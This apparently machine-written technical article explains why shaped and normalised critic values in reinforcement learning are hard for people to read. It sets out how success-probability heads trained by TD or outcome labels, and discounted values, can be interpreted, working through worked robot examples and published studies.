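# Success-probability and auxiliary prediction heads as human-readable value signals in reinforcement learning

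## Why the value estimates of a shaped agent are hard to read

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward lies ahead. A person supervising a robot would like to use this prediction as a running estimate of how well things are going, but it is usually unreadable. Designers add hints to the reward to speed up learning, and training code then rescales the result, so people outside the training run can't tell what a prediction of 2.6 means. One remedy is to give the agent a readout head, an extra output that learns to predict something people understand. For instance, a success-probability head predicts the chance that the agent will complete its task.

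### Rewards, returns and the critic

For example, a robot might have to carry a cup to a table. At each step it is in some situation, called its state, and picks an action using a rule called its policy. A designer who cares only about whether the cup reaches the table might give a reward of 1 when the cup stands on the table and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from picking up the cup until it is on the table or the floor.

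Rewards arrive one at a time, but a good action now may pay off only much later, so learning has to work with the total still to come. That total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours agents that finish quickly.

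The same robot in the same state will sometimes succeed and sometimes slip, so the return varies. The value function V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate these averages, and the learned estimate that helps train the policy is called the critic. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse.

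A critic could wait for the end of each episode and compare its prediction with the return that actually came in. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. After a single step from state s to state s′, it moves the old prediction towards the reward just received plus the new prediction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Suppose the critic predicts 0.50 before a step and 0.70 after it, and the step gives no reward. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the earlier prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The critic is using its own later prediction as the target for an earlier one, which is called bootstrapping. Over many episodes, this carries the effect of a success at the table back to the states that led there. The rule is the same whatever r measures, so the critic learns to predict the sum of whatever reward the designer supplies.

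### Reward shaping

A reward of 1 for putting the cup in the right place on the table and 0 otherwise describes the task accurately but is hard to learn from. An untrained robot moves more or less at random and may go through thousands of episodes without succeeding. Until it succeeds, every return is 0, so the robot has no basis for preferring one action to another. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts such sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

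Designers commonly use reward shaping, which means they add a term F to the task reward R, train the agent on R + F, and still judge the finished agent by R alone. Large projects do this too. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to win a video game with a reward that also counted things such as deaths and resources.

Rewards added to guide an agent towards a goal can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the failure with a numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal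 adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so a loop there and back earns 1, and repeating it forever earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

### Shaping that a reader can undo

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a function that gives every state a number (how close the robot is to the table, say), and pays the agent for changes in it:

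F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, suppose Φ rises by 3 with each step forward. The reward for a step forward is still −1 + 3 = 2, but the reward for a step back is now −1 − 3 = −4. The total reward for the loop is −2, the same as without shaping.

The same cancellation determines what happens to the critic. Along an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards contribute this to the return:

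[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later term except the last one, which is the discounted potential of the final state. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, that term is zero as well. (In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within bounds.) Only −Φ(s₀) is left. It depends on where the robot started and not at all on what it did next, so it comes out of the average unchanged:

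V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

V′ is the value under the shaped reward, and V is the value under the original reward. Action values shift in the same way: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the actions keep their order and the best policy remains the best. Klassen notes that the identities hold for any policy. A result limited to optimal policies would be of little use for interpreting a critic's estimates, which normally describe the agent's current, imperfect policy.

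A reader who has Φ can therefore add it back to the critic's output, and should. Suppose γ = 1, the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and Φ is the fraction of the distance to the table that the robot has covered. When the robot is halfway there and has a 70% chance of success, the critic outputs 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. When it is nine tenths of the way there and has a 95% chance, the critic outputs 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The output falls even though success has become more likely. Adding Φ recovers the success probabilities, 0.70 and 0.95.

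The better the potential Φ, the less information a shaped agent's value estimates contain. A good Φ approximates the optimal value function, so it points the agent in the right direction from every state. If Φ matched that function exactly, the optimal value under the shaped reward would be zero in every state.

Undoing the shift takes some care. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the potential must also be zero where a time limit cuts a training episode short, or part of it stays in the return. The paper also proposes adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which can make early exploration more efficient. The constant is b/(γ − 1), where b is the desired change in the reward per step. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the constant is −1, so the critic reads 1 too high in every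 non-terminal state. An offset like this doesn't change which action has the highest value, but Bahrpeyma observes that it affects any comparison of a value with a fixed threshold. An alarm meant to sound when the value drops below 0.5 relies on such a comparison.

The potential may also change during training, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which describes a potential that keeps improving throughout. The guarantee about optimal policies still holds for changing potentials if the shaping term is computed correctly, but recovering V requires the current Φ and a critic that has adapted to it.

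### Shaping that a reader cannot undo

For shaping of any kind, the value under the shaped reward is the original value plus the average sum of the shaping rewards still to come. With a potential, that second part is −Φ(s), which the designer can look up. With other kinds of shaping, it depends on where the policy will take the robot and how long it will stay there. No formula for it exists in advance. To subtract it, someone would first have to learn it, and that means training a second prediction anyway. (Other forms carry a risk for behaviour as well: Ng and colleagues proved that any of them may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment.)

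The cup example shows how far a value estimate can be from the probability of success. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and, to discourage it from dropping the cup, 0.1 for each step it holds the cup, with no discounting. In each of the three states below, every episode lasts the stated number of further steps, and the robot holds the cup throughout, whether or not it succeeds at the end.

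| State | Chance of success | Steps remaining | Value from success | Value from holding the cup | Critic reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C | 90% | 60 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The critic ranks state A above state B, although the robot succeeds far more often from B. The robot is exactly as likely to succeed from C as from B, yet the critic's value for C is almost five times as high. The critic has learned the sum of its rewards perfectly, but most of that sum is shaping reward for holding a cup.

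A reader also can't recover the success probability from the value estimate alone. An estimate of 2.6 fits a 60% chance of success with 20 steps to go (0.6 + 2.0), certain success with 16 steps to go (1.0 + 1.6), and a 10% chance with 25 steps to go (0.1 + 2.5). Knowing that the bonus is 0.1 per step doesn't help unless the reader also knows how many steps remain, which the critic doesn't output separately.

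A constant bonus would do no damage in a discounted task that never ends, because it would raise the value of every state by the same amount. Müller and Kudenko show that a constant reward at every step is equivalent to a constant potential when the task is discounted. The cup episodes, however, end at different times, so the total bonus differs from state to state.

### How normalisation removes the units

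Very large, small or uneven rewards make a neural network hard to train, so training code commonly rescales them. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) describes how this works in PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The code keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards and divides each new reward by the running standard deviation (a measure of spread) of that sum.

If the divisor is 4, the critic outputs 0.65 at A and 0.35 at B. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and could easily be mistaken for probabilities of success, but the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.90. If the divisor later falls to 2, the outputs double to 1.3 and 0.7, although the robot's chances of success have not changed. Such drift is to be expected because the distribution of rewards commonly shifts while the policy is changing. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running statistics cause trouble when this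 happens.

Dividing rewards by a constant can be reversed if the constant was saved. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) runs into this problem when it reuses the critic from a language model's training to guide the search for better text. Where the training code had rescaled the rewards, the critic's output is rescaled too and cannot simply be added to raw rewards, so the method uses an approximation.

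Subtracting the average reward does more harm because it happens at every step, so long episodes lose more than short ones. If the average is 0.12 per step, A drops from 2.6 to 0.2, B from 1.4 to 0.8, and C from 6.9 to −0.3. B now correctly comes first, but only by luck, since C has the same 90% chance of success and comes last. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales rewards without centring them because a shift can change the optimal policy in episodic tasks.

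Clipping, which replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, makes value estimates even harder to read. With a limit of 1, rewards of 1 and 100 both become 1, and no later correction can recover the difference. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) objects that clipping does not preserve the meaning of the original problem.

Some methods avoid the loss of units. PopArt, which *K-Score* describes briefly, rescales the targets the critic learns from while preserving its output on the original scale. It does not remove the effect of shaping, so a critic trained with PopArt would still output 2.6 at A.

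### A separate prediction for people

The agent learns poorly without shaping, so removing it to make the critic readable would do more harm than good. The alternative is to keep the shaped critic for training the policy and learn a separate prediction for people to read.

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) argue for this division in *Explainable robotic systems*. They observe that action values belong to the domain of the reward function and need not mean anything in the domain of the problem. A robot might go left because that action has the highest available value, −0.181, but this figure would be useless to a non-expert, whereas a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal needs no explanation. In one of their methods, a table of action values drives the policy, and a second table, of success probabilities, serves only to explain it. They point out that the reward can then take any form,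 including shaping terms that a non-expert would struggle to interpret, while the success signal can stay sparse, with a non-zero value only when the robot completes the task.

In a neural network, a success-probability head can provide the same information as that second table. An accurate head would output 0.6 at A and 0.9 at both B and C, regardless of the size of the holding bonus or the current divisor. These are probabilities under the robot's current policy, so the head has to relearn them as the policy changes. The head does not improve the policy. If the holding bonus has taught the robot to prefer a route through A, the robot will keep taking that route, but the person watching will now see 60% on the display instead of an encouraging 2.6. The display doesn't show how much time remains. B and C look identical on it, though one is 5 steps from the end and the other is 60, so a person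 waiting for the cup would need another prediction to tell them apart.

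## Learning the probability of success from a yes-or-no outcome

The simplest readout head predicts whether the task will succeed. Designers can train it by the same methods as a critic, using a separate reward of 1 when the task succeeds and 0 at every other step, with no discounting (γ = 1). The value of a state then equals the probability that the current policy will succeed from it.

### Why the value is a probability

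When the robot carries the cup, the plain return is 1 if the cup reaches the table and 0 if it doesn't. No other total is possible. The value is the average return, so:

V(s) = 1 × P(success from s) + 0 × P(failure from s)

V(s) = P(success from s)

From state A the robot succeeds in six attempts out of ten, so the average return is 0.6.

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) ran an early test of TD learning on a random walk that scored 1 if it ended at the right-hand edge and 0 if it ended at the left, so the expected score was the probability of ending on the right. For robot planning, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* that the value is the probability that the robot reaches a goal state before a failure state.

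Their proof assumes that the episode ends at the first goal or failure state. Without that condition, the robot could lift the cup, put it down and lift it again for another reward of 1. The value would then be the expected number of successes, which can be well above 1.

For the value to be a probability of success, the reward must also be just the yes-or-no outcome. *π*0.6* (2025) uses the same success-or-failure label for each episode, but its reward is −1 for each step and a large penalty for failing. In successful episodes, the value therefore represents minus the number of steps remaining, which is useful to someone waiting for the task to finish but isn't a probability.

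### Labelling every step with the final outcome

The most direct way to train the head is to wait until an attempt ends and then give every step in it the same label z, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the Monte Carlo method. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets its update beside the TD one, and for a success probability p it becomes:

p(s) ← p(s) + α[z − p(s)]

The labels are correct on average, because a state with a 60% chance of success gets the label 1 in 60% of attempts. But each label is either 0 or 1, with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at A. After 100 separate attempts through A, the average label is still typically about 5 percentage points off. Long episodes don't help much, since the 20 steps between A and the end all share one outcome.

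On the other hand, an outcome label doesn't depend on any other prediction being right. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) used labels from completed episodes for this reason. It trained small predictors on the internal features of existing robot policies, and it accepted noisier targets to avoid the instability of bootstrapping on features that nobody had trained for consistent prediction. (It discounted its labels by 0.99 per step, so its predictors did not learn plain probabilities.)

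### Learning from the next prediction

One-step TD learning replaces most of those labels with the head's own next prediction. The target for a step from s to s′ is:

- 1 if the step ends the episode in success
- 0 if the step ends the episode in failure
- p(s′) otherwise

A prediction can be a better training target than the actual outcome, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day a new position leads into it, and the player happens to win. Outcome labelling marks the new position as a win, whereas TD learning gives it a 10% chance of winning. The TD estimate is much more accurate, because the win came from luck later in the game.

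Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, work out how much noise this removes. The variance of the outcome label splits into two parts:

Var(z | s) = Var(p(s′) | s) + average of p(s′)[1 − p(s′)]

The TD target varies only with what happens in the next step. Suppose the step after A takes the robot to a state with a 70% chance of success or to one with a 50% chance, equally often. The outcome label has a variance of 0.24, and the TD target has a variance of 0.01. The other 0.23 comes from luck after the next step. This calculation assumes that the predictions for the next states are already correct, which they are not early in training.

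Sutton's random walk experiment shows how the choice of training target affects accuracy. Each walk started in the middle of a row of seven positions and moved left or right at random until it reached an edge. The true probabilities of finishing at the right edge from the five inner positions were, from left to right, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. When the learner trained repeatedly on each of 100 sets of ten walks until its predictions stopped changing, one-step TD came closest to the true probabilities and training on outcome labels did worst. Training on outcome labels gave the best fit to the ten recorded walks, but partly by fitting chance variation in them.

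When the learner saw each walk only once, the best method was TD(λ) with a λ of about 0.3. TD(λ) also applies each change in prediction to earlier states, with a weight of λᵏ for a state k steps back. A λ of 0 gives one-step TD, and a λ of 1 gives the same total changes as outcome labels. One-step TD did worse because it passes information back only one state per walk. In the cup example, if every prediction starts at 0, the first success changes only the prediction for the last state before the table. The prediction at A, 20 steps from the end, does not change until the twentieth attempt at the earliest.

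#### When bootstrapping helps, and when it misleads

TD learning gains more over outcome labelling when different attempts pass through the same states more often. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of 100 versions of a web page that all lead to one checkout page. Outcome labelling estimates the sales from each version using only that version's visitors. TD learning estimates the chance of a sale at the checkout from everyone who reached it, then multiplies that by each version's click rate. A robot that approaches the table by many routes can pool its experience of the last few steps in the same way.

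In one of their simulations, with 120 layers of five states each and 2,000 recorded runs, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of outcome labelling's. For the difference in value between two states, it was up to 100 times smaller. The rewards in that test were spread along the whole run, so the figures don't carry over directly to a single yes-or-no outcome. TD also has no advantage when attempts never share a state. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, also attribute the gain to pooling, and prove that TD's variance is no higher than outcome labelling's when values are stored in a table and there is enough data.

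Pooling biases predictions when the input leaves out something that affects success. Suppose the robot grips the cup firmly in half of its attempts and loosely in the other half, succeeding 90% of the time with a firm grip and 50% with a loose one. The camera shows the grip at the start but not near the table, so the best available prediction near the table is 70%. TD learning carries that 70% back to the start for both grips, whereas training on outcome labels would give the correct 90% and 50% there. Cheikhi and Russo describe the same bias for a checkout page where the chance of a sale depends on which version the visitor saw. Adding the whole history to the input would remove the bias, but hardly any two attempts would then share a state, so the advantage of pooling would be lost.

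Using TD with a neural network adds a further risk. Sutton proved that one-step TD converges on average to the right predictions if every episode ends, the learning rate is small enough and the inputs for different states are linearly independent, as they are when each state has its own entry in a table. A network that generalises across camera images doesn't meet these conditions. Cheikhi and Russo point out that when a model can only approximate the true values, the main guarantee for TD is weaker, in that TD converges to an approximation with a larger error than outcome labelling would reach.

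### Which loss to use

The loss is the penalty that training tries to make small. Two common choices for a prediction q and an outcome z are:

squared error = (q − z)²

cross-entropy = −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q)

Squared error and cross-entropy both train the prediction q toward the true probability of success p. The expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at q = p. The slope of the expected cross-entropy is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is also zero at q = p. If the target is instead the next prediction, a number between 0 and 1, each expected loss is smallest when q equals the target's average, because the target affects the loss only through that average, apart from a term that doesn't depend on q.

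Absolute error, |q − z|, is one loss that lacks this property. For any state with a chance of success above 50%, such as 60%, the prediction that minimizes the expected error is 1, so the head would learn to make yes-or-no guesses instead of estimating the probability.

Cross-entropy and squared error differ in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. Networks usually produce a probability with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the head outputs 0.01 and the attempt succeeds, the correction that reaches the sigmoid's input is about 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.02 under squared error. A head trained with squared error can therefore recover slowly from a confident mistake. But the cross-entropy penalty grows without limit as a mistake becomes more confident, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect.

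Park and colleagues' proposition that the value equals the success probability is correct, but it does not hold under two changes they make in training. First, they multiply the squared error by 0.7 when the prediction is below the target and by 0.3 when it is above. They describe this as discouraging overestimation, but it penalises predictions that are too low more heavily, which pushes the output up. With final outcomes as targets, it would turn a 60% chance into a prediction of 78%. Second, they use a discount factor below 1, which pulls the output down. Their trained scores may therefore rank plans well without being probabilities.

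### Episodes that stop before the task does

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the robot is still holding the cup at that point, the attempt has neither succeeded nor failed, but many programs record a 0, as they would for a failure.

The time limit can make the head underestimate states like C, which is 60 steps from the end and has a 90% chance of success. If the limit always arrives 50 steps after C, no attempt from C finishes, and the head learns that the chance of success is zero. If half of the attempts have enough time left, it learns 45%. An observer would conclude that the robot is bad at long carries, when the estimates are low because the training code cuts attempts short.

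Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the right way to treat a time limit depends on why it exists. If the deadline is part of the task, as when the cup must arrive within a minute, running out of time is a real failure and the target is 0, but the input must include the remaining time. If the limit exists only to give the agent more varied practice, the target at the cut-off should be the prediction for the last state reached. The prediction at C can then still be 90% despite the interruption, provided that other episodes begin closer to the table and train the head on what happens there.

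In one of their test tasks, the better action depends on how much time is left before a real deadline. A car waits in a queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue advances it one place with a probability of 50%, while overtaking advances it with a probability of 80% but causes a collision 10% of the time. For a car one place from the exit with one step left, the chance of success is 50% if it stays and 80% if it overtakes. With five steps left, staying every time gives 97% and overtaking every time gives 89%. A head without a clock in its input would have to output some average of the probabilities for these situations.

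Pardo and colleagues observed such averaging in a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps. The agent that received the remaining time learned a value that fell correctly as the end approached, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant value. In a small grid with a limit of three steps, bootstrapping without the remaining time as an input also spread value from the goals to squares too far away to reach them in time, so the agent headed for goals it could not reach. Outcome labels avoid this error because they are based on what happened within the limit.

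An interrupted attempt has no outcome label. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 succeed, 10 fail and 30 are interrupted by a limit that is not part of the task. Counting the 30 as failures gives a success rate of 60%, while discarding them gives 86%. If all 30 would eventually have ended, the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Discarding them gives the right rate only if slow attempts succeed as often as quick ones. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a study early. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) treats such cases as censored, meaning that they carry incomplete information about the event, and builds on a method that learns from them by TD-style updates.

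### A second table beside the Q-table

Cruz and colleagues put the undiscounted result to work in the table of success probabilities that they keep beside the table of action values. They call it the P-table. After each step, the program updates both:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The update for P replaces the reward r with a success flag φ, which is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and drops the discount factor. The rest of the update, including the learning rate, is the same. The action a′ is the one the robot chooses next, so P estimates the probability of success under the policy in use, including its exploratory actions and mistakes. The extra table doubles the memory required, which is a modest drawback.

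The test used a simulated robot that starts in one room of a six-room building and has to find a table in another. Two symmetric routes lead to the table. Each of the four rooms along the way also has an exit from the building, and the robot fails if it takes one. It can go left, go right or stay where it is. The reward was 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving the building, and the Q-values used a discount factor of 0.9. The experiment trained 20 agents for 300 episodes each.

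For comparison, the program also estimated the probability of success for each action in each room by dividing the number of times the action occurred in successful episodes by the total number of times it occurred. At the end of training, both methods gave success rates of around 90% from the first room. The mean squared error between them was 0.0117 for going left, 0.0110 for going right and 0.0178 for staying. Taking square roots, the typical gap was between 10 and 13 percentage points.

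The P-table does not match the counts very closely. As a control, the experiment added random noise to the counts, which produced errors of 0.0187 to 0.0245. The P-table's errors were smaller, but not by a wide margin. In a second version of the task, where 10% of moves could go astray, the P-table's errors were 0.0153 to 0.0171, and for moving right the noisy control was slightly closer to the counts than the P-table was.

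The counts are a weak standard, though, because they pool episodes from all of training. Suppose a robot succeeds in half of its first 100 episodes and in 95% of the next 200. Its pooled success rate is 80%, so a P-table that correctly showed 95% for the final policy would appear to be 15 points too high. In the version with stray moves, the P-table did end up higher than the counts. Early failures are a more likely explanation than the missing discount, which Cruz and colleagues cite, because the counts have no discount either. A fairer test would stop the learning and run the final policy for 1,000 new episodes. If the success rate were about 90%, this would estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point.

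### eVTA0: the same idea with a large network

A table can't hold every image that a robot's camera might produce. Wu and colleagues built eVTA0, a network that predicts the probability of success from a written task description and five recent camera observations. It is a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) with a small output head and a sigmoid. They use the predicted probability as a reward for training robot policies and don't display it to people, but it is the same quantity that such a display would show.

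Two theorems support the method. The first says that correct predictions average to their own next value:

average of p at the next step, given everything so far = p now

If the robot's chance of success is 60% in state A, it may be 70% or 50% a moment later, but it should still average 60%. If the average were higher, the original 60% would have been too low. The average prediction over all attempts that pass through A should therefore stay at 60% until the end, even though the prediction rises to 100% in successful attempts and falls to 0% in the others. A video of a successful attempt will usually show the prediction rising, but if it rises on average over all attempts, the predictions are wrong.

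The second theorem says that bootstrapping can recover these predictions from final outcomes alone. The argument works backwards:

1. At the last step, set the prediction equal to the outcome, 1 or 0.
2. One step earlier, choose the prediction that has the smallest mean squared error against that outcome, given everything seen so far. The best choice is the average outcome, which is the probability of success.
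3. One step earlier again, do the same with the prediction from step 2 as the target. The best choice is the average of that prediction, and by the first theorem this is the probability of success at the earlier moment.
4. Repeat until the start of the episode.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect fitting at every step and access to the full history. The actual model meets none of these conditions, and its short window of observations could cause the same kind of bias as the hidden grip did.

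eVTA0 trains on all steps together by minimising squared error. The target at the last step is the outcome, and at every other step it is the prediction from a second copy of the model, which also receives the next observation. Every 16 training steps, the parameters of this copy, called the target network, move a tenth of the way towards those of the main model. Without this slowly changing copy, each adjustment to the model would immediately shift its own targets, and errors could feed back into the targets. But if the copy changes too slowly, its targets are out of date. In tests on simulated tasks, predictions generally got worse when the interval between updates was longer than 16 training steps.

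Wu and colleagues also trained a version on outcome labels. On recordings of expert demonstrations, the TD version's predictions rose much more consistently as the task advanced, scoring 0.84 against the outcome-label version's 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The outcome-label version had a slightly smaller squared error for its final predictions, 0.04 against 0.06. The higher consistency score doesn't necessarily mean better predictions, because a correct probability need not rise steadily. For a policy that nearly always succeeds, the probability should start close to 1 and hardly change.

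Wu and colleagues depart from the theory by giving failed attempts a target between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the attempt resembles a successful one. They do this because some failed attempts in the training data were close to finishing when they ran out of time. These targets may make a better training reward, but they cause the head to overestimate the probability of success. If 60% of attempts succeed and the failures get an average target of 0.2, the head learns to predict 68%.

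### What the probability depends on

A reading of 60% is a prediction about one policy under particular conditions, rather than a fact about the cup and the table. It can change when the policy or any of the conditions changes.

The estimated probability of success depends most on the agent's policy. In the six-room task, the two routes are mirror images and equally difficult. Yet after 50 episodes of the version without stray moves, Cruz and colleagues' counts put the chance of success at 70% for going right and 48% for going left, because the agents had so far learned more about the right-hand route. In the version with stray moves, the estimates were 51% for right and 69% for left. By the end of training, the difference had almost disappeared. A low estimate may therefore mean that the task is hard, or only that the agent hasn't learned it yet.

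The predicted probability reflects how the agent behaved during training, including its random exploratory moves, so it can be lower than the chance of success under the best possible play. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) simulates a spaceship that has to escape from a corner full of black holes within ten steps. From one square, it reports a 60% chance of escape if the ship moves down. Two moves down from there are enough to escape, and every move goes where the pilot intends, so a perfect pilot would always escape. The figure is only 60% because the agent was still exploring. Its exploration setting was 0.7, which in the usual version of the method means picking a random move 70% of the time. Estimating the chance under best play requires training a different prediction, for example by bootstrapping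 from the best next action instead of the one the agent chose.

The probability of success also depends on the starting conditions. Wu and colleagues had a real robot arm pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor. Before further training, the policy succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with familiar placements and in 8 of 25 with unfamiliar distances and rotations. The overall rate of 64% is far from the rate for either group. A head would predict a separate probability for each kind of placement if it could tell them apart from its input; otherwise, its output would depend on how common each kind was in training. After two rounds of further training, the policy succeeded in 42 of the 50 trials instead of 32, so a head fitted only to the old policy would now predict too low a probability. For this reason, Wu and colleagues keep retraining eVTA0 on new attempts as the policy improves.

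In a game, the probability of success depends on the opponent. An agent that trains against copies of itself learns to predict its chance of beating a copy, so a prediction of 50% is a poor guide to its chances against a beginner or a champion.

Finally, someone has to define success, for example by deciding whether a cup that arrives half empty counts. Muñoz and colleagues divide the spaceship's mission into three stages and average the stages' probabilities to get a "global" probability of success. But the ship has to complete all three stages. If it had a 50% chance of completing each stage it reached, the average would be 50%, but its chance of completing all three would be 12.5%.

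## How discounting mixes likelihood with delay

A success-probability head uses a discount factor of 1, but most agents train their critics with a smaller one, such as 0.95 or 0.99. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, such a critic outputs a number between 0 and 1 that falls as success becomes less likely or takes longer. A slow, reliable robot can therefore score lower than a faster, less reliable one, even though the number looks like a probability of success.

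### What a discounted success value measures

Suppose an attempt succeeds after T steps. Discounting multiplies the reward of 1 by γ once for each step, so the return is γᵀ. A failed attempt returns 0. The value is the average over all attempts:

V(s) = E[γᵀ × 1(success)]

Here E stands for the average, and 1(success) equals 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Only successful attempts contribute, so the value is a product:

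V(s) = P(success from s) × (average of γᵀ over successful attempts)

(The earlier formula for the return counts the very next reward in full, which would make the exponent T − 1. The difference is a single factor of γ.)

| State | Chance of success | Steps remaining | Value at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20 | 0.215 | 0.491 | 0.588 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 0.696 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
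| C | 90% | 60 | 0.041 | 0.492 | 0.848 |

With γ = 0.95, C has a value of only 0.041, although the robot succeeds from there 90% of the time. With γ = 0.99, A and C have almost the same value. A reader also can't recover the chance of success or the delay from the value alone, because at γ = 0.95 a value of 0.215 fits a 60% chance of success with 20 steps left, certain success with 30 steps left, or a 28% chance with 5 steps left.

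Knowing the average delay isn't enough either. If half of the successes from C took 10 steps and half took 110, the average would still be 60. But the value at γ = 0.95 would be 0.27 instead of 0.04, nearly all of it from the 10-step successes.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that the discounted value never exceeds the probability of success, and that it may rank policies differently because it favours early success. Discounting does not change the ranking when every episode has the same fixed length and the reward comes at the end, because it then shrinks every policy's value by the same factor. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which defines a discounted value for reaching a safe region, notes that a policy's discounted and undiscounted values are positive in the same states. A discounted value of zero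 therefore still means that the policy has zero probability of reaching the region from that state.

### Success before an interruption

The discounted value can be read exactly as a probability. Suppose that before each step, something outside the robot's control has a 1 − γ chance of ending the attempt. The robot then gets through T steps with probability γᵀ, so the discounted value is the probability that it succeeds before an interruption. At γ = 0.95, a robot in C has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 steps and a 90% chance of succeeding if it does, so its discounted value is 4.1%.

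*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the general form of this result. If an episode has the same chance of stopping at every step, the expected undiscounted reward up to the stopping time equals the discounted value. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) also interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step.

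A display could therefore accurately label C's 4.1% as "chance of success before an interruption, at a 5% risk per step". That label is useful only when such a risk exists, and nobody is interrupting the robot in the cup example. Real interruptions may also depend on where the robot is or what it does. For example, people may bump into it more often in a doorway. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate in such cases. The risk also depends on how often the software makes decisions. If the robot made twice as many decisions per second, C would be 120 steps from the end and its value would fall from 0.041 to 0.002, even though the robot moved in the same way.

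Discounting can make predictions about avoiding failure look too optimistic. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the chance of surviving to a random stopping time is a weighted average of the chances of surviving to each moment, with the earliest moments weighing most. If a robot always holds the cup for 60 steps and then always drops it, its chance of still holding the cup at the stopping time is 95% at γ = 0.95. Readers need to allow for the horizon in the same way when interpreting other discounted predictions, such as those that OpenAI Five makes about buildings in the video game Dota 2.

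### Why designers discount anyway

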